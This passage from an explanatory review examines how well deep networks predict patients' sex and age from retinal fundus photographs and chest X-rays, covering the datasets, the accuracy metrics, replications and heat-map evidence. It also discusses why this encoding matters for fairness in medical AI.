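# Sex and age encoded in retinal images, chest X-rays and ICU time series: how well they are predicted and why it matters for fair medical AI

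## What it means for medical data to encode sex and age

Researchers say that medical data "encode" sex and age when a neural network can predict them from traces in the images or measurements, without being given either as an input. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained networks on photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye. The networks estimated a patient's age to within about three years on average and usually told men from women. Other groups have predicted sex and age from chest X-rays and, less accurately, from the vital signs and blood tests recorded over time in an intensive care unit (ICU).

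For some years the encoding of sex and age was mostly a curiosity. Then *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) showed that networks also recognise self-reported race in X-rays, which radiologists had thought almost impossible. Earlier studies had already found that disease models wrongly classified Black and female patients as healthy more often than white and male ones, so the result made the encoding of sex and age a fairness question too. Gichoya and colleagues called for audits of medical AI by race, sex and age.

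### The data

A fundus photograph is a colour picture of the back of the eye. It shows the retina, its blood vessels, the optic disc (where the optic nerve leaves the eye) and the macula (the small area responsible for sharp central vision). Eye doctors use it to look for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retinal vessels caused by diabetes, and glaucoma, which changes the optic disc. High blood pressure also leaves marks on the retina. Much of the research uses images from UK Biobank and EyePACS. UK Biobank is a cohort of about 500,000 volunteers who were aged 40 to 69 when they joined between 2006 and 2010, and 67,725 of them had retinal imaging. EyePACS is a US screening service for diabetic eye disease that works with more than 300 clinics. In the samples that Poplin and colleagues used, about 90% of the UK Biobank patients were white and few had diabetes, while most EyePACS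 patients were Hispanic and most had diabetes.

Chest radiography is the most common imaging examination in the world. A radiologist checks the X-ray for an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly), fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion), a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), signs of infection and much else, and writes a report. In all three of the main research datasets, software extracted the disease labels from these reports. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) released 224,316 X-rays of 65,240 patients at Stanford Hospital, with labels for 14 observations. *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) describes 227,835 imaging studies of 65,379 emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. NIH ChestX-ray14, from the US National Institutes of Health, contains 112,120 images and grew out of *ChestX-ray8* (2017),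 which had eight disease labels. Its patients are younger than those in the other two datasets. *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that 0.9% of the NIH images are of patients aged 80 to 100, compared with 15.1% in MIMIC-CXR and 16.0% in CheXpert.

An ICU time series records a patient's heart rate, blood pressure, breathing rate, oxygen saturation, temperature, laboratory results, drugs and fluids over time. Clinicians watch it for signs of deterioration and summarize parts of it in scores. A common one is SOFA (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment), which runs from 0 to 24 and rises as organs fail. The MIMIC-IV database covers patients at the same Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes a version with 73,181 ICU stays.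 Newer releases have 94,458, according to *M3*, a paper on querying the database through language models. The eICU database has 200,859 stays from 208 US hospitals in 2014 and 2015 (Pollard, Johnson and colleagues, 2018, *The eICU Collaborative Research Database*). Because the Boston hospital is not among them, researchers can train on one database and test on the other, which is called external validation. Both databases store each patient's age and sex in a separate table, which researchers leave out when they test whether age and sex can be predicted from the measurements alone.

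### From input to representation to answer

These data enter a neural network as numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel or the heart rate at each hour. The network is a long chain of arithmetic with adjustable weights. Poplin and colleagues used one with 22 million parameters for retinal photographs. Training starts from random weights. For each example, the network computes an answer, and the training software compares it with the known label and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After many passes through the training set, if all goes well, the network gives good answers for examples it was not trained on.

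Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, divide such a network into two parts. The many layers of the "backbone" turn the input into a list of numbers, the representation (or embedding). A final prediction layer then multiplies each of those numbers by a weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability. For a representation z₁, …, zₙ the last step is

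p = σ(w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ + b),

where the w's and b are learned weights and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. One backbone can feed several prediction layers. The chest X-ray models in Glocker and colleagues' study computed 14 probabilities, one per condition, from a single shared representation. Foundation models take this further: a developer trains a large backbone on many unlabelled images or records, and other people attach small prediction layers to it for particular diseases.

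Nobody decides in advance what each number in a representation stands for, so none is labelled "age", even if a developer could work out age from several of them together.

### Three claims

The claim that a model "knows" a patient's age can mean three things. The first is that the input data contain information about age, so a network trained to predict age from them can do so. The second is that a disease model's internal representation contains this information, even though its developers trained it only to detect, say, pleural effusion. The third is that the disease model's output depends on this information, so removing it would change the estimated probability of effusion.

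Researchers can show that the data contain age by training a network on age labels and testing it on new patients. To show that a disease model's representation contains age, they freeze the backbone and train a small classifier, called a probe, on its output. Yang and colleagues did this for chest X-rays, skin images and retinal photographs and found age and sex information in the disease models. Liao and Voldman (2024), in *Learning and diSentangling patient static information from time-series Electronic hEalth Records (STEER)*, found the same in networks that predicted death or SOFA scores from ICU data. Neither result shows that the models' predictions depend on age or sex. Testing that requires an intervention, such as deleting the age information from the representation and measuring how much the predictions change.

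If a model's answer depends on age information, its representation must contain that information, and so must the input, since a network cannot extract what is not there. Neither inference works in reverse. For example, suppose a representation has just two numbers and the disease layer adds them. A woman's X-ray gives (3, 1) and a man's gives (1, 3), so both get a disease score of 4. A probe that subtracts the second number from the first gets +2 for the woman and −2 for the man, which separates them. The representation encodes sex, but sex makes no difference to the disease score. Glocker and colleagues illustrate this situation with coloured shapes, where the same two features separate blue from orange under one set of weights and crosses from circles under another. They contrast it with a case in which colour and shape go together so closely that solving one task largely solves the other,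 and a model cannot keep the two apart.

Something close to the toy case happens in real models. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) could predict sex very accurately from the models' representations of MIMIC-CXR images, yet removing it barely changed how well the models detected ten findings. Heart failure was harder to predict from the representations, but removing it affected detection far more. Their method removes only information that a linear formula can find, so the models could still have depended on sex in ways it missed.

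A model's dependence on sex or age is not always a fault. Breast cancer is more common in women, and Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) point out in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* that a model that ignored such facts might do worse for patients. Dependence becomes a problem when sex or apparent age is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being evidence of the disease. A model that uses such a shortcut is likely to make mistakes on atypical patients, such as men with breast cancer, and may fail in a hospital with a different mix of people. Shortcuts are hard to distinguish from legitimate dependence when the disease and the attribute are associated with similar features in the data. For example, glaucoma becomes more common with age, and Sharma (2026) notes in *Shortcut or Overlap?* that ageing and glaucoma both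 alter the optic disc.

### Reading the accuracy figures

For sex, most studies report the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a model scores a random member of one group above a random member of the other. Suppose a network gives three women scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 for "female" and two men scores of 0.6 and 0.2. The woman has the higher score in five of the six possible woman-man pairs (all but 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. The share of patients labelled correctly also depends on the chosen cut-off, so an AUC of 0.97 does not mean that the network labels 97% of patients correctly.

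Predictions of age in years are usually scored by mean absolute error (MAE), the average size of the gap between predicted and true age. If five patients are aged 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 and the predictions are 44, 49, 63, 68 and 75, the gaps are 4, 1, 3, 2 and 5 years, so the MAE is 3 years. Predicting 60 for every patient would give gaps of 20, 10, 0, 10 and 20 years, an MAE of 12 years.

How good an MAE is depends on the error from always guessing the average age, which is larger when ages vary more. That error was 7.06 years in Poplin and colleagues' UK Biobank validation set, 8.48 in their EyePACS set and 13.6 in the NIH chest X-rays that Brown and colleagues used. A network with an MAE of 7 years would be nearly useless on the UK Biobank set and rather good on the NIH X-rays. The age labels are also a little coarse, because Poplin and colleagues had only birth years for UK Biobank, and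 eICU groups together everyone over 89.

Some studies turn age into a yes-or-no question and report an AUC for it. Liao and Voldman, for example, split their ICU patients at the median age of 67. Such an AUC cannot be compared with an MAE from retinal photographs to decide which data reveal age better, because it measures only whether the model ranks the older group above the younger one. If the five patients above are split at 60, the guesses rank everyone aged 60 or over above everyone younger, so the AUC is 1.0. If the guesses were instead 61, 62, 63, 64 and 65, the order would still be perfect and the AUC still 1.0, but the MAE would be 11.4 years, hardly better than always guessing 60. The AUC also ignores the size of the age gap between wrongly ranked patients. With a split at 67, ranking a 66-year-old above a 68-year-old lowers it as much as ranking a 25-year-old above a 90-year-old.

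### Error rates and fairness gaps

Fairness studies measure errors in disease prediction. The false negative rate is the share of patients with a disease whom the model misses. The false positive rate is the share of patients without the disease whom the model flags. A fairness gap is the difference in either rate between groups. If a model misses effusion in 10 of 100 affected patients over 80 and in 30 of 100 affected patients under 40, the false negative rates are 10% and 30%, and the gap is 20 percentage points.

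The error rate to compare depends on which mistake does the harm. Yang and colleagues choose the rate for the mistake that leaves a sick patient untreated. This is the false negative rate for effusion or cardiomegaly, but the false positive rate for "No Finding", because a positive result for that label means that the X-ray looks healthy.

Both rates depend on the cut-off above which the software raises a flag, but AUC does not. A model can rank sick patients above healthy ones equally well within each sex and still miss a larger share of sick women than of sick men, because sick women get somewhat lower scores and the hospital applies one cut-off to everybody. Other papers measure unfairness differently. Kim and colleagues compare AUCs between groups, and Brown and colleagues estimate how quickly error rates change with age, so a "gap" may not mean the same quantity in different papers.

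### What the recorded sex label captures

Researchers score sex predictions against a recorded label. In UK Biobank, that label came from a central health-service register and was in some cases changed to match the participant's own answer, so the field mixes administrative and self-reported data. MIMIC-IV stores "administrative gender". Papers often use "sex" and "gender" for the same column, so it is safest to read either word as "the recorded label".

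That label does not directly record hormones, chromosomes or gender identity, though for most people it agrees with all three. Chromosomal and self-reported sex disagree for 0.04% of UK Biobank participants, according to an earlier analysis cited in *Mapping diversity in gender identity and gender roles across sex and age*. *The UK Biobank resource with deep phenotyping and genomic data* identifies 652 people (0.134%) whose sex chromosomes appear to be neither XX nor XY, and notes that a mismatch between chromosomal and self-reported sex can also come from sample mishandling or clerical error. In *All of Us*, a large US cohort, 1.11% of participants have a gender identity that differs from their sex at birth, according to *Navigating electronic health record accuracy by examination of sex incongruent conditions*.

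Discrepancies at the UK Biobank rate are far too rare to explain why a sex classifier falls short of a perfect AUC. They matter more for individual patients. When a network's prediction contradicts the recorded sex, it can't be determined from the image alone whether the network is wrong, the sex was recorded incorrectly, or the patient's body doesn't match what the label implies.

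## Sex and age in retinal photographs

Doctors have examined the retinas of living patients since the mid-1800s without learning to tell men's from women's. Poplin and colleagues, mostly at Google, wanted to predict risk factors for heart disease from fundus photographs, and the standard list of those factors includes age and sex.

They trained on 96,082 photographs of 48,101 UK Biobank participants and 1,682,938 photographs of 236,234 EyePACS patients, 284,335 people in all. They trained two versions of Inception-v3, a standard image-recognition network design. One learned sex and smoking status, and the other learned the numerical traits, which were age, body mass index, blood pressure and HbA1c (a blood test that reflects sugar levels over recent months). To keep the networks from memorising their examples, they stopped training once performance on a small held-back set of images stopped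 improving. For the final prediction, they averaged the outputs of ten networks trained on the same data.

The predicted age was off by an average of 3.26 years for 12,026 UK Biobank participants whose data were not used in training, and by 3.42 years for 999 EyePACS patients. Both errors are less than half of those from always guessing the mean age. The AUC for sex was 0.97 in both groups. Other traits were predicted much less accurately. The AUC for smoking was 0.71, and the predicted systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two readings) was off by an average of 11.35 mmHg, compared with 14.57 mmHg from always guessing the mean.

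Both test groups came from the same sources as the training data. The UK Biobank group was a fifth of the same cohort, photographed with the same model of camera, and the EyePACS group was a sample from the same screening service in 2015, within the period the training images cover. No patient was in both training and test, but a network could still have relied on quirks of these cameras and clinics. Poplin and colleagues thought the predictions would probably generalise because the results were similar in two such different populations, but it was mostly other research groups that tested this.

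### Replications and tests elsewhere

Google's study, published in a journal in 2018, prompted much guessing about what its network used to predict sex. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, list theories they had heard from fellow eye doctors, ranging from the thickness of the optic nerve to traces of mascara. Google had not shared the network, so they trained their own on 70% of the UK Biobank photographs. It correctly predicted the recorded sex for 82.9% of the images in a held-out tenth. Google's network did better, as did a Japanese model released publicly by the National Institute of Informatics (2023), which had an AUC of 0.971 and an accuracy of 92.0%. But Dieck and colleagues had far fewer images than Google.

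Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) wanted to know whether doctors could build such a model without writing code, and reported the results in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*. They uploaded 173,819 UK Biobank photographs to a Google service that designs and trains a network automatically. On participants photographed later in the same project, the AUC was 0.93 and the accuracy 86.5%. Accuracy fell to 78.6% on 252 photographs from Moorfields, a specialist eye hospital in London, whose patients were older and much more likely to have eye disease.

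Nearly all of that fall in accuracy came from eyes with disease at the fovea, the centre of the macula. The model predicted sex correctly for 85.4% of the 144 photographs without such disease, about as well as in UK Biobank, and for 69.4% of the 108 photographs with it. Age did not explain the difference, and men and women had foveal disease equally often. So the model did carry over to a new hospital and a newer camera for eyes without foveal disease. However, both datasets are British and anonymised, so Korot and colleagues could not rule out that a few people were in both.

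Their UK Biobank test set also contained one image for which the recorded sex and the genetic sex disagreed, and the model predicted the genetic sex. This may be a coincidence, because the model contradicted the recorded sex for about one image in seven anyway.

Tests in other populations gave similar figures. Betzler, Yang and colleagues (*Gender Prediction for a Multiethnic Population via Deep Learning*, 2021) used 172,170 photographs of 9,956 Malay, Chinese and Indian adults in Singapore. Their AUC was 0.87 for single photographs and 0.94 when they combined all of a person's photographs. Gerrits, Elen and colleagues (*Age and sex affect deep learning prediction of cardiometabolic risk factors*, 2020) also got better results by combining photographs. In 3,000 participants of the Qatar Biobank, averaging over four photographs per person cut the age error from 3.21 to 2.78 years and raised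 the AUC for sex from 0.96 to 0.97. In Seoul, Kim, Noh and colleagues (*Effects of Hypertension, Diabetes, and Smoking on Age and Sex Prediction*, 2020) reached an age error of 3.06 years and an AUC for sex above 0.96. They randomly divided images rather than people between training and test, so many people were probably in both, which may have made their results for healthy participants look slightly better than they should.

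| Study | Training images | Tested on | Sex | Age error (MAE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poplin and colleagues, 2017 | 1,779,020 | other patients from the same two sources | AUC 0.97 | 3.26 and 3.42 years |
| Dieck and colleagues, 2020 | 70% of UK Biobank's | another 10% of UK Biobank's | 82.9% correct | – |
| Kim and colleagues, 2020 | 216,866 | other images from the same hospital | AUC above 0.96 | 3.06 years |
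| Gerrits and colleagues, 2020 | part of 12,000 | 600 people from the same biobank | AUC 0.97 | 2.78 years |
| Korot and colleagues, 2021 | 173,819 | later UK Biobank participants | AUC 0.93, 86.5% correct | – |
| Korot and colleagues, 2021 | as above | Moorfields | 78.6% correct | – |
| Betzler and colleagues, 2021 | 137,511 | other people in the same study | AUC 0.94 | – |
| National Institute of Informatics, 2023 | 131,031 | validation images | AUC 0.971, 92.0% correct | – |

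A 2023 systematic review, *Deep Learning Algorithms for Screening and Diagnosis of Systemic Diseases*, reports AUCs of 0.85 to 0.97 for predicting sex and errors of 2.43 to 6.33 years for predicting age. The amount of training data explains some of the spread but not all of it, since Gerrits and colleagues matched Google's results with 12,000 images. They attribute this partly to their uniform data, which came from one camera type, one building and a fairly homogeneous population, and acknowledge that this makes their model less likely to work elsewhere.

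Sex is harder to predict in some groups than in others. In Singapore, the AUC per person was 0.96 for people under 65 and 0.90 for those over 65. For single photographs centred on the optic disc, the AUC was 0.91 for Malay and Chinese participants and 0.88 for Indian participants, although each community supplied about a third of the examinations.

### What differs between male and female retinas

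The networks' success led eye doctors to re-examine the photographs. In *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (Dieck's paper is a reply to it and borrows its title), Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2020) measured features that specialists already had names for. They photographed the right eyes of 112 healthy young adults and recorded the shape of the optic disc, the angles at which the large vessels leave it, and the colour of the retina in eight circles around it. Women's discs were slightly more oval, with a shortest diameter 0.86 times the longest, compared with 0.91 in men. The artery running up and out from the disc lay closer to the macula in women, at 58° from the horizontal, compared with 64° in men.

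Women's retinas were also greener and bluer, and men's redder. Yamashita and colleagues think this is because men have a thinner choroid, the layer of blood vessels behind the retina, so its large vessels show through. A simple formula using seven of these measurements predicted sex with an AUC of 0.78. The group later used 42 measurements from people over 40 on the Japanese island of Kumejima and got an AUC of 0.80.

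Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery*, object that the 2020 study tested about 40 measurements on one set of eyes without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual threshold, one test in 20 comes out positive by chance. In their own, more careful design, they trained a network on healthy eyes and used its heat maps only to suggest hypotheses. They screened these on 100 new photographs and tested those that passed on 400 more. In men, the area around the disc was darker and the vessels had more branches. The darker area agrees with the lower green and blue values that Yamashita and colleagues measured in men, which is reassuring because these eyes came from Vancouver and Yamashita's came from Japan.

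The differences were small, though, between 0.19 and 0.30 standard deviations. If such a measurement is roughly normally distributed in both sexes, a difference of 0.3 standard deviations gives an AUC of only 0.58. A network with an AUC of 0.97 must therefore combine many weak differences, or use a feature nobody has measured yet.

Two possible cues to sex, eye length and macular thickness, are only partly visible in a photograph. Men's eyes are longer, by almost a millimetre in the 2020 study, and on Kumejima longer eyes went with more male-looking retinas within each sex, so some of the signal may just be eye size. The macula is also thinner in women, and in 2026 *Effects of age, sex, and axial length on macular structure and perfusion* confirmed this in every zone measured, even after adjusting for eye length. Optical coherence tomography (OCT), a scan that records the retina in depth,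 shows this thickness. According to the 2023 review, one group found that networks predicted sex better from OCT scans of the macula than from photographs.

Sex differences in retinal photographs seem to emerge around puberty. Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2023), in *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters*, photographed 109 schoolchildren every year and tried to predict their sex from 54 measurements. The AUC was 0.56 at age eight and a half, 0.46 at nine and a half, 0.66 at ten and a half and 0.73 at eleven and a half. Each figure is uncertain because the sample is small, but the rise over the last two years is unlikely to be due to chance. They suggest that sex hormones are the cause.

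The adult retina does not seem to reflect a person's current hormone level. Gerrits and colleagues trained a network to predict testosterone from retinal photographs, and it reached an R² of 0.54. (R² is the share of the variation that the predictions account for, where 0 is no better than always guessing the mean and 1 is perfect.) When they trained it on women only and on men only, R² fell to 0.03 and 0.04. The network had been predicting sex, and men and women differ greatly in testosterone. The smaller training sets do not explain the drop, because R² was still 0.48 when they trained on a random half of the data that included both sexes.

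Dieck and colleagues tested a genetic explanation. Women usually have two X chromosomes, and each cell switches off one at random, so a woman's tissues are a patchwork of cells that use different copies. In the light-sensitive cells, this might form a pattern that men, with one X, cannot have. Women with Turner syndrome have a single X and therefore no patchwork. If the network had relied on the pattern, it should have classed their retinas as male. It classed 33 of their 36 photographs as female, and the researchers dropped the hypothesis.

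### Why heat maps do not settle the question

A heat map colours an image according to how much each region contributed to a network's answer. Poplin and colleagues made their maps with smaller, less accurate networks than those that produced their main results, so strictly the maps explain a different model. They showed 100 maps per trait to three ophthalmologists without telling them which trait each map was for. For age, the ophthalmologists agreed that the vessels were highlighted in 95% of the maps. For sex, they reported the optic disc in 78%, the vessels in 71% and "nonspecific features" in half. Betzler and colleagues' published example maps all highlight the disc. Korot and colleagues' maps highlight the disc and the large vessels that arch above and below the macula, while their Moorfields results point to the fovea.

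Even where the maps agree, they only show which areas of the photograph affect the prediction. If the optic disc is bright on a map, the network may be using its shape, colour, size or the vessels that cross it. Dieck and colleagues slid a grey square across each photograph and recorded how much the sex score changed at every position. The score depended strongly on the area around the disc in 80% of 120 photographs and on the centre of the macula in about half. They then drew boxes around the disc and the fovea in 15,000 photographs to check whether position, size or distance separated men from women, but the two groups largely overlapped.

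After looking through hundreds of photographs that the network had classified with confidence, the researchers eventually noticed that the angle between the vessels leaving the disc differed between the sexes, as Yamashita and colleagues had also found. They then built an online quiz to see whether people could use this difference. The 210 participants got a short lesson, practised on 50 photographs with feedback and then classified 50 more. They averaged 54%, slightly better than chance, and the best reached about 70%. Ophthalmologists did no better than the other participants. If the network relied mostly on vessel angles, people who had learned to look for them should have come closer to its 82.9%.

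A later attempt to teach people to tell sex from retinal photographs may have worked better. VCHRI's *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference* (2024), a news item about Delavari's group in Vancouver, reports that both ophthalmologists and non-experts became better at detecting the difference.

Removing a structure from the photographs tests its importance more directly than a heat map does. Kim and colleagues in Seoul painted over the blood vessels with the colour of their surroundings and trained new networks on the altered photographs. Accuracy for age fell clearly, so the vessels must carry information about age that the rest of the retina does not duplicate. Betzler and colleagues found an AUC for sex of 0.69 on 649 test photographs in which the disc was out of frame, and concluded that the disc is the main structure involved. This is plausible, but those photographs also lack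 the roots of all the large vessels, and 0.69 is still well above chance. Korot's model correctly predicted sex for 77.0% of 714 UK Biobank photographs that specialists had rejected as too poor to assess. The information about sex seems to be spread over much of the image, in differences too faint for a person to notice.

Colour is probably not essential for predicting sex. The Seoul group rescaled the red, green and blue values of every photograph to remove overall differences in colour and contrast, and their networks still predicted sex with an AUC above 0.96. However, versions of Dieck's network with and without a similar correction often disagreed about the same photographs. Networks apparently use colour when it is available but can manage without it. This kind of rescaling does not remove local patterns, such as a darker area around the optic disc.

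### Hypertension, diabetes and smoking

High blood pressure, diabetes and smoking all damage small blood vessels, so they might make a retina look older. *Artificial intelligence applications in Parkinson's disease via retinal imaging* (2026) describes how the gap between predicted and true age has become a health measure. The Seoul study examines most directly how the three conditions affect the predictions, because its training images all came from people with none of them.

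Kim and colleagues predicted age with an error of 3.06 years in healthy people, 3.46 in people with hypertension, 3.55 in people with diabetes and 2.76 in smokers (2.65 in the paper's abstract). R² fell more sharply, from 0.92 in healthy people to 0.75 in people with hypertension or diabetes and 0.86 in smokers. They conclude that ageing and vascular disease change the retina in different ways.

The evidence for this is weaker than it seems. Ages varied much more in the healthy group (a standard deviation of 15.8 years, against 9.7 with hypertension), and R² drops when ages vary less, even if the predictions are just as good. If ages in the hypertension group were as spread out as in the healthy group, its errors would give an R² of about 0.91, calculated from the published figures. The people with hypertension and diabetes were also about ten years older on average, and the network was less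 accurate for older people in general. Its error depended far more on age than on any of the conditions. Between the ages of 30 and 59, the error was 2.60 years for healthy people, 2.69 with hypertension and 2.84 with diabetes. From 60 on, it was 4.96 for healthy people and slightly lower in all three other groups.

These figures show the size of the errors but not their direction. According to a summary from a co-author's laboratory, the conditions made the network overestimate age. That would fit the idea that they make the retina look older, but it seems inconsistent with the results for smokers, whose ages the network predicted most accurately.

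Sex predictions changed little, with AUCs above 0.96 in all four groups. A weaker effect may exist in older women. In *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2026) combined their 42 measurements into an index from 0 (male-looking) to 1 (female-looking) for 1,653 healthy eyes on Kumejima. The average was 0.35 for men and 0.64 for women. Women with hypertension scored 0.68, compared with 0.63 for other women, and women with diabetes scored 0.74, compared with 0.64. However, only 27 women had diabetes, and sex was the only significant factor when all the factors were analysed together. Smokers looked more male overall because most of them were men.

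Predicting sex is harder in diabetic retinopathy, since the disease visibly changes the retina. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2025) used 2,967 EyePACS photographs of patients with retinopathy, selected so that men and women were similar in age, ethnicity, HbA1c and severity. A network first trained on everyday photographs predicted sex with an AUC of 0.72, and one first trained to predict sex from healthy eyes reached 0.75. Both are far below 0.97, but the training set had only 2,071 images, and the group's earlier network for healthy eyes reached 0.73 with 3,306.

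The heat maps were more surprising. They highlighted the macula in women and the optic disc and outer vessels in men, whereas the group's earlier maps of healthy eyes had highlighted the same regions in both sexes. Delavari and colleagues suggest that retinopathy may take a different course in each sex, with women more prone to swelling of the macula and men to the growth of abnormal new vessels. They present this as a hypothesis, since the maps cannot show which lesions, if any, the network relied on. The pattern may also have little to do with diabetes. Their 2023 paper cites a study that used a network designed to be interpretable, in which the disc was mostly evidence for men and the macula mostly evidence for women.

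### Foundation models and generated retinas

The 2025 and 2026 figures are mostly lower than those from 2017 to 2023 because researchers no longer aim to predict sex as accurately as possible. They now measure how much information about sex is present in foundation models, which were not trained to predict it. The best-known foundation model for the retina is RETFound, which was trained to fill in hidden parts of 904,170 fundus photographs.

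Sharma tested RETFound and two other models with linear probes in November 2026. On ODIR-5K, a collection of 6,713 photographs from many clinics, the probes predicted sex with an AUC of 0.61 to 0.62 and age with an R² of 0.08 to 0.18. On PAPILA, a glaucoma dataset of 420 photographs, the AUC was 0.66 to 0.73 and the R² 0.34 to 0.65. The same method applied to chest X-ray models gave an AUC above 0.99 for sex. The lower retinal figures may be due to the small datasets, or the models may have kept little of the information in the photographs. The linearity of the probes does not explain them, because more flexible probes predicted sex about as well.

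Results on UK Biobank suggest that how well models predict sex and age depends a good deal on the data. In *Evaluation of Clinically Steerable Retinal Image Generation from Foundation Model Latent Spaces*, Wakefield-Skórniewska and Papież (2026) tested four retinal foundation models on this dataset, including RETFound, and all four predicted sex and age well. URFound and PRETI generally did best, but PRETI had an advantage because its developers had given it each patient's age and sex during training.

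The main purpose of their study was to generate artificial retinal photographs from a description of a person, such as age, sex and blood pressure status. They trained a small network to turn the description into the representation that a foundation model would compute for such a person. A second network then drew a photograph from that representation. In principle, this could get around the limits of heat maps, because one could generate a "male" and a "female" version of a retina and compare them.

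The generated images do not yet support that use. The foundation model used to produce each set of images could recover the requested sex and age from them almost perfectly. Wakefield-Skórniewska and Papież then tested an ordinary classifier trained only on real photographs. It identified sex correctly in 72.5% of real images but in only 57.6% to 63.7% of generated ones, depending on the foundation model, compared with about 50% for guessing. The generated "male" and "female" images evidently differ in ways that the foundation models can detect, but these differences only partly match those between real male and female retinas.

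The classifier's R² for age fell from 0.62 to 0.40 even when the researchers generated no new images and only compressed and reconstructed real photographs. They suspect that it had been relying on traces of the camera or the imaging process, which the reconstruction removed. Losing fine detail in the retina itself would have the same effect.

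## Sex and age in chest X-rays

A chest X-ray shows much more of the body than a retinal photograph, including the lungs, heart, ribs, spine, shoulder blades, lower neck and the soft tissue around the chest. Several of these differ between men and women or change visibly with age. Networks trained on chest X-rays tell adult men from adult women with almost no mistakes and usually estimate age to within a few years.

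### Why sex is easy to predict

X-rays pass through air more easily than through tissue, so a woman's breasts cast a pale shadow over the lower part of her lungs. Men and women also differ in body shape and heart size. In *Using Deep Neural Networks for Predicting Age and Sex in Healthy Adult Chest Radiographs*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2021; not the Yang of the fairness study described earlier) trained networks on X-rays from a hospital in Taiwan. Their heat maps for sex highlighted the breast shadow and the lower neck. In *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020) found that the breasts stood out, as they had expected, but so did the shoulder blades.

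Jabbour and colleagues tested their networks on 1,000 held-out patients from MIMIC-CXR and another 1,000 from CheXpert, and the AUC for sex rounded to 1.00 on both. They also had X-rays from 1,296 patients with acute respiratory failure. A network pretrained on disease labels from the two large datasets reached an AUC of 0.96 after training on fewer than 1,000 of these patients.

Sex is harder to predict from children's chest X-rays than from adults'. Yi, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Radiology "forensics"*, used the NIH dataset and got an AUC of 1.0 when they trained and tested on patients of all ages, but 0.91 with children's X-rays only. AuntMinnie's conference preview, *Deep learning tool plumbs X-rays for patient gender, age*, gives the accuracies as 98% and 83%. Gozes and Greenspan (2019), in *Deep Feature Learning from a Hospital-Scale Chest X-ray Dataset*, also found that most of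 their network's mistakes about sex were in young patients.

That is what one would expect if the networks rely largely on features that develop at puberty. An AUC of 0.91 is still far above chance, though. Some of that performance must come from teenagers, since the children's group went up to age 18, and some may come from skeletal differences that exist before puberty. Only about 5% of the NIH X-rays are of children, so the network also had far fewer of them to learn from.

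### What changes with age

The Taiwanese group averaged its heat maps within five-year age bands and found that the highlighted regions changed with age. For patients in their twenties, the network responded mainly to the first ribs, the spine, the rib cage and the manubrium (the top part of the breastbone). The cartilage that joins the first rib to the breastbone turns to bone in the teens and twenties, and forensic scientists use that rib to estimate age at death. These regions mattered less in older patients, and from about 40 the maps highlighted the heart and the aortic arch, the bend in the body's main artery just above the heart. The arch widens with age and collects calcium, which appears white on an X-ray.

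Other groups' maps mostly agree. The maps in *Age prediction using a large chest X-ray dataset* (Karargyris, Kashyap and colleagues, 2019) highlighted the neck, collarbones, spine, aortic arch and mediastinum (the space between the lungs). In *Chest radiography as a biomarker of ageing* (Mitsuyama, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2023), the top of the mediastinum, where the arch lies, raised the predicted age most. Jabbour and colleagues' maps highlighted bones and joints, and they suspected that their network was measuring bone density.

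Age can also stand in for other facts about a patient. Jabbour and colleagues' network predicted from X-rays whether patients were on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, with an AUC of 0.70. Predicting from age alone gave the same AUC, so the network was probably detecting age in the X-rays rather than signs of poverty.

### Healthy adults in Taiwan and Japan

The most accurate predictions come from the Taiwanese study by Yang and colleagues, which used 66,643 X-rays of 47,060 adults who had come to the hospital for health screening between 2008 and 2017. They held back 6,664 images for testing, each from a person with only one X-ray in the dataset. The predicted age was off by 2.1 years on average. For sex the AUC was 0.9999943. The test set had 3,440 X-rays of women and 3,224 of men, and the network put only about 63 of the roughly 11 million woman-man pairs in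 the wrong order.

The test conditions were very favourable. Software had removed every image with signs of lung disease, injury, surgery or an implant from both the training and test sets, and all the images came from one hospital. Half the people in the test set were 35 or younger. The training set included few people over 60, and the network tended to underestimate their age. Yang and colleagues acknowledge most of this and recommend adding local images to the training set before using the model elsewhere.

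Mitsuyama and colleagues trained a model to predict age from chest X-rays of healthy people at two Japanese institutions. Its errors were 2.5 and 2.6 years on other people from those institutions, and 3.0 years at a third that had supplied no training data. That loss of accuracy is modest, but all three institutions were Japanese and saw healthy people at routine check-ups. At the third institution, the error was much larger for people over 80, at 7.9 years.

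### Unselected patients in Britain

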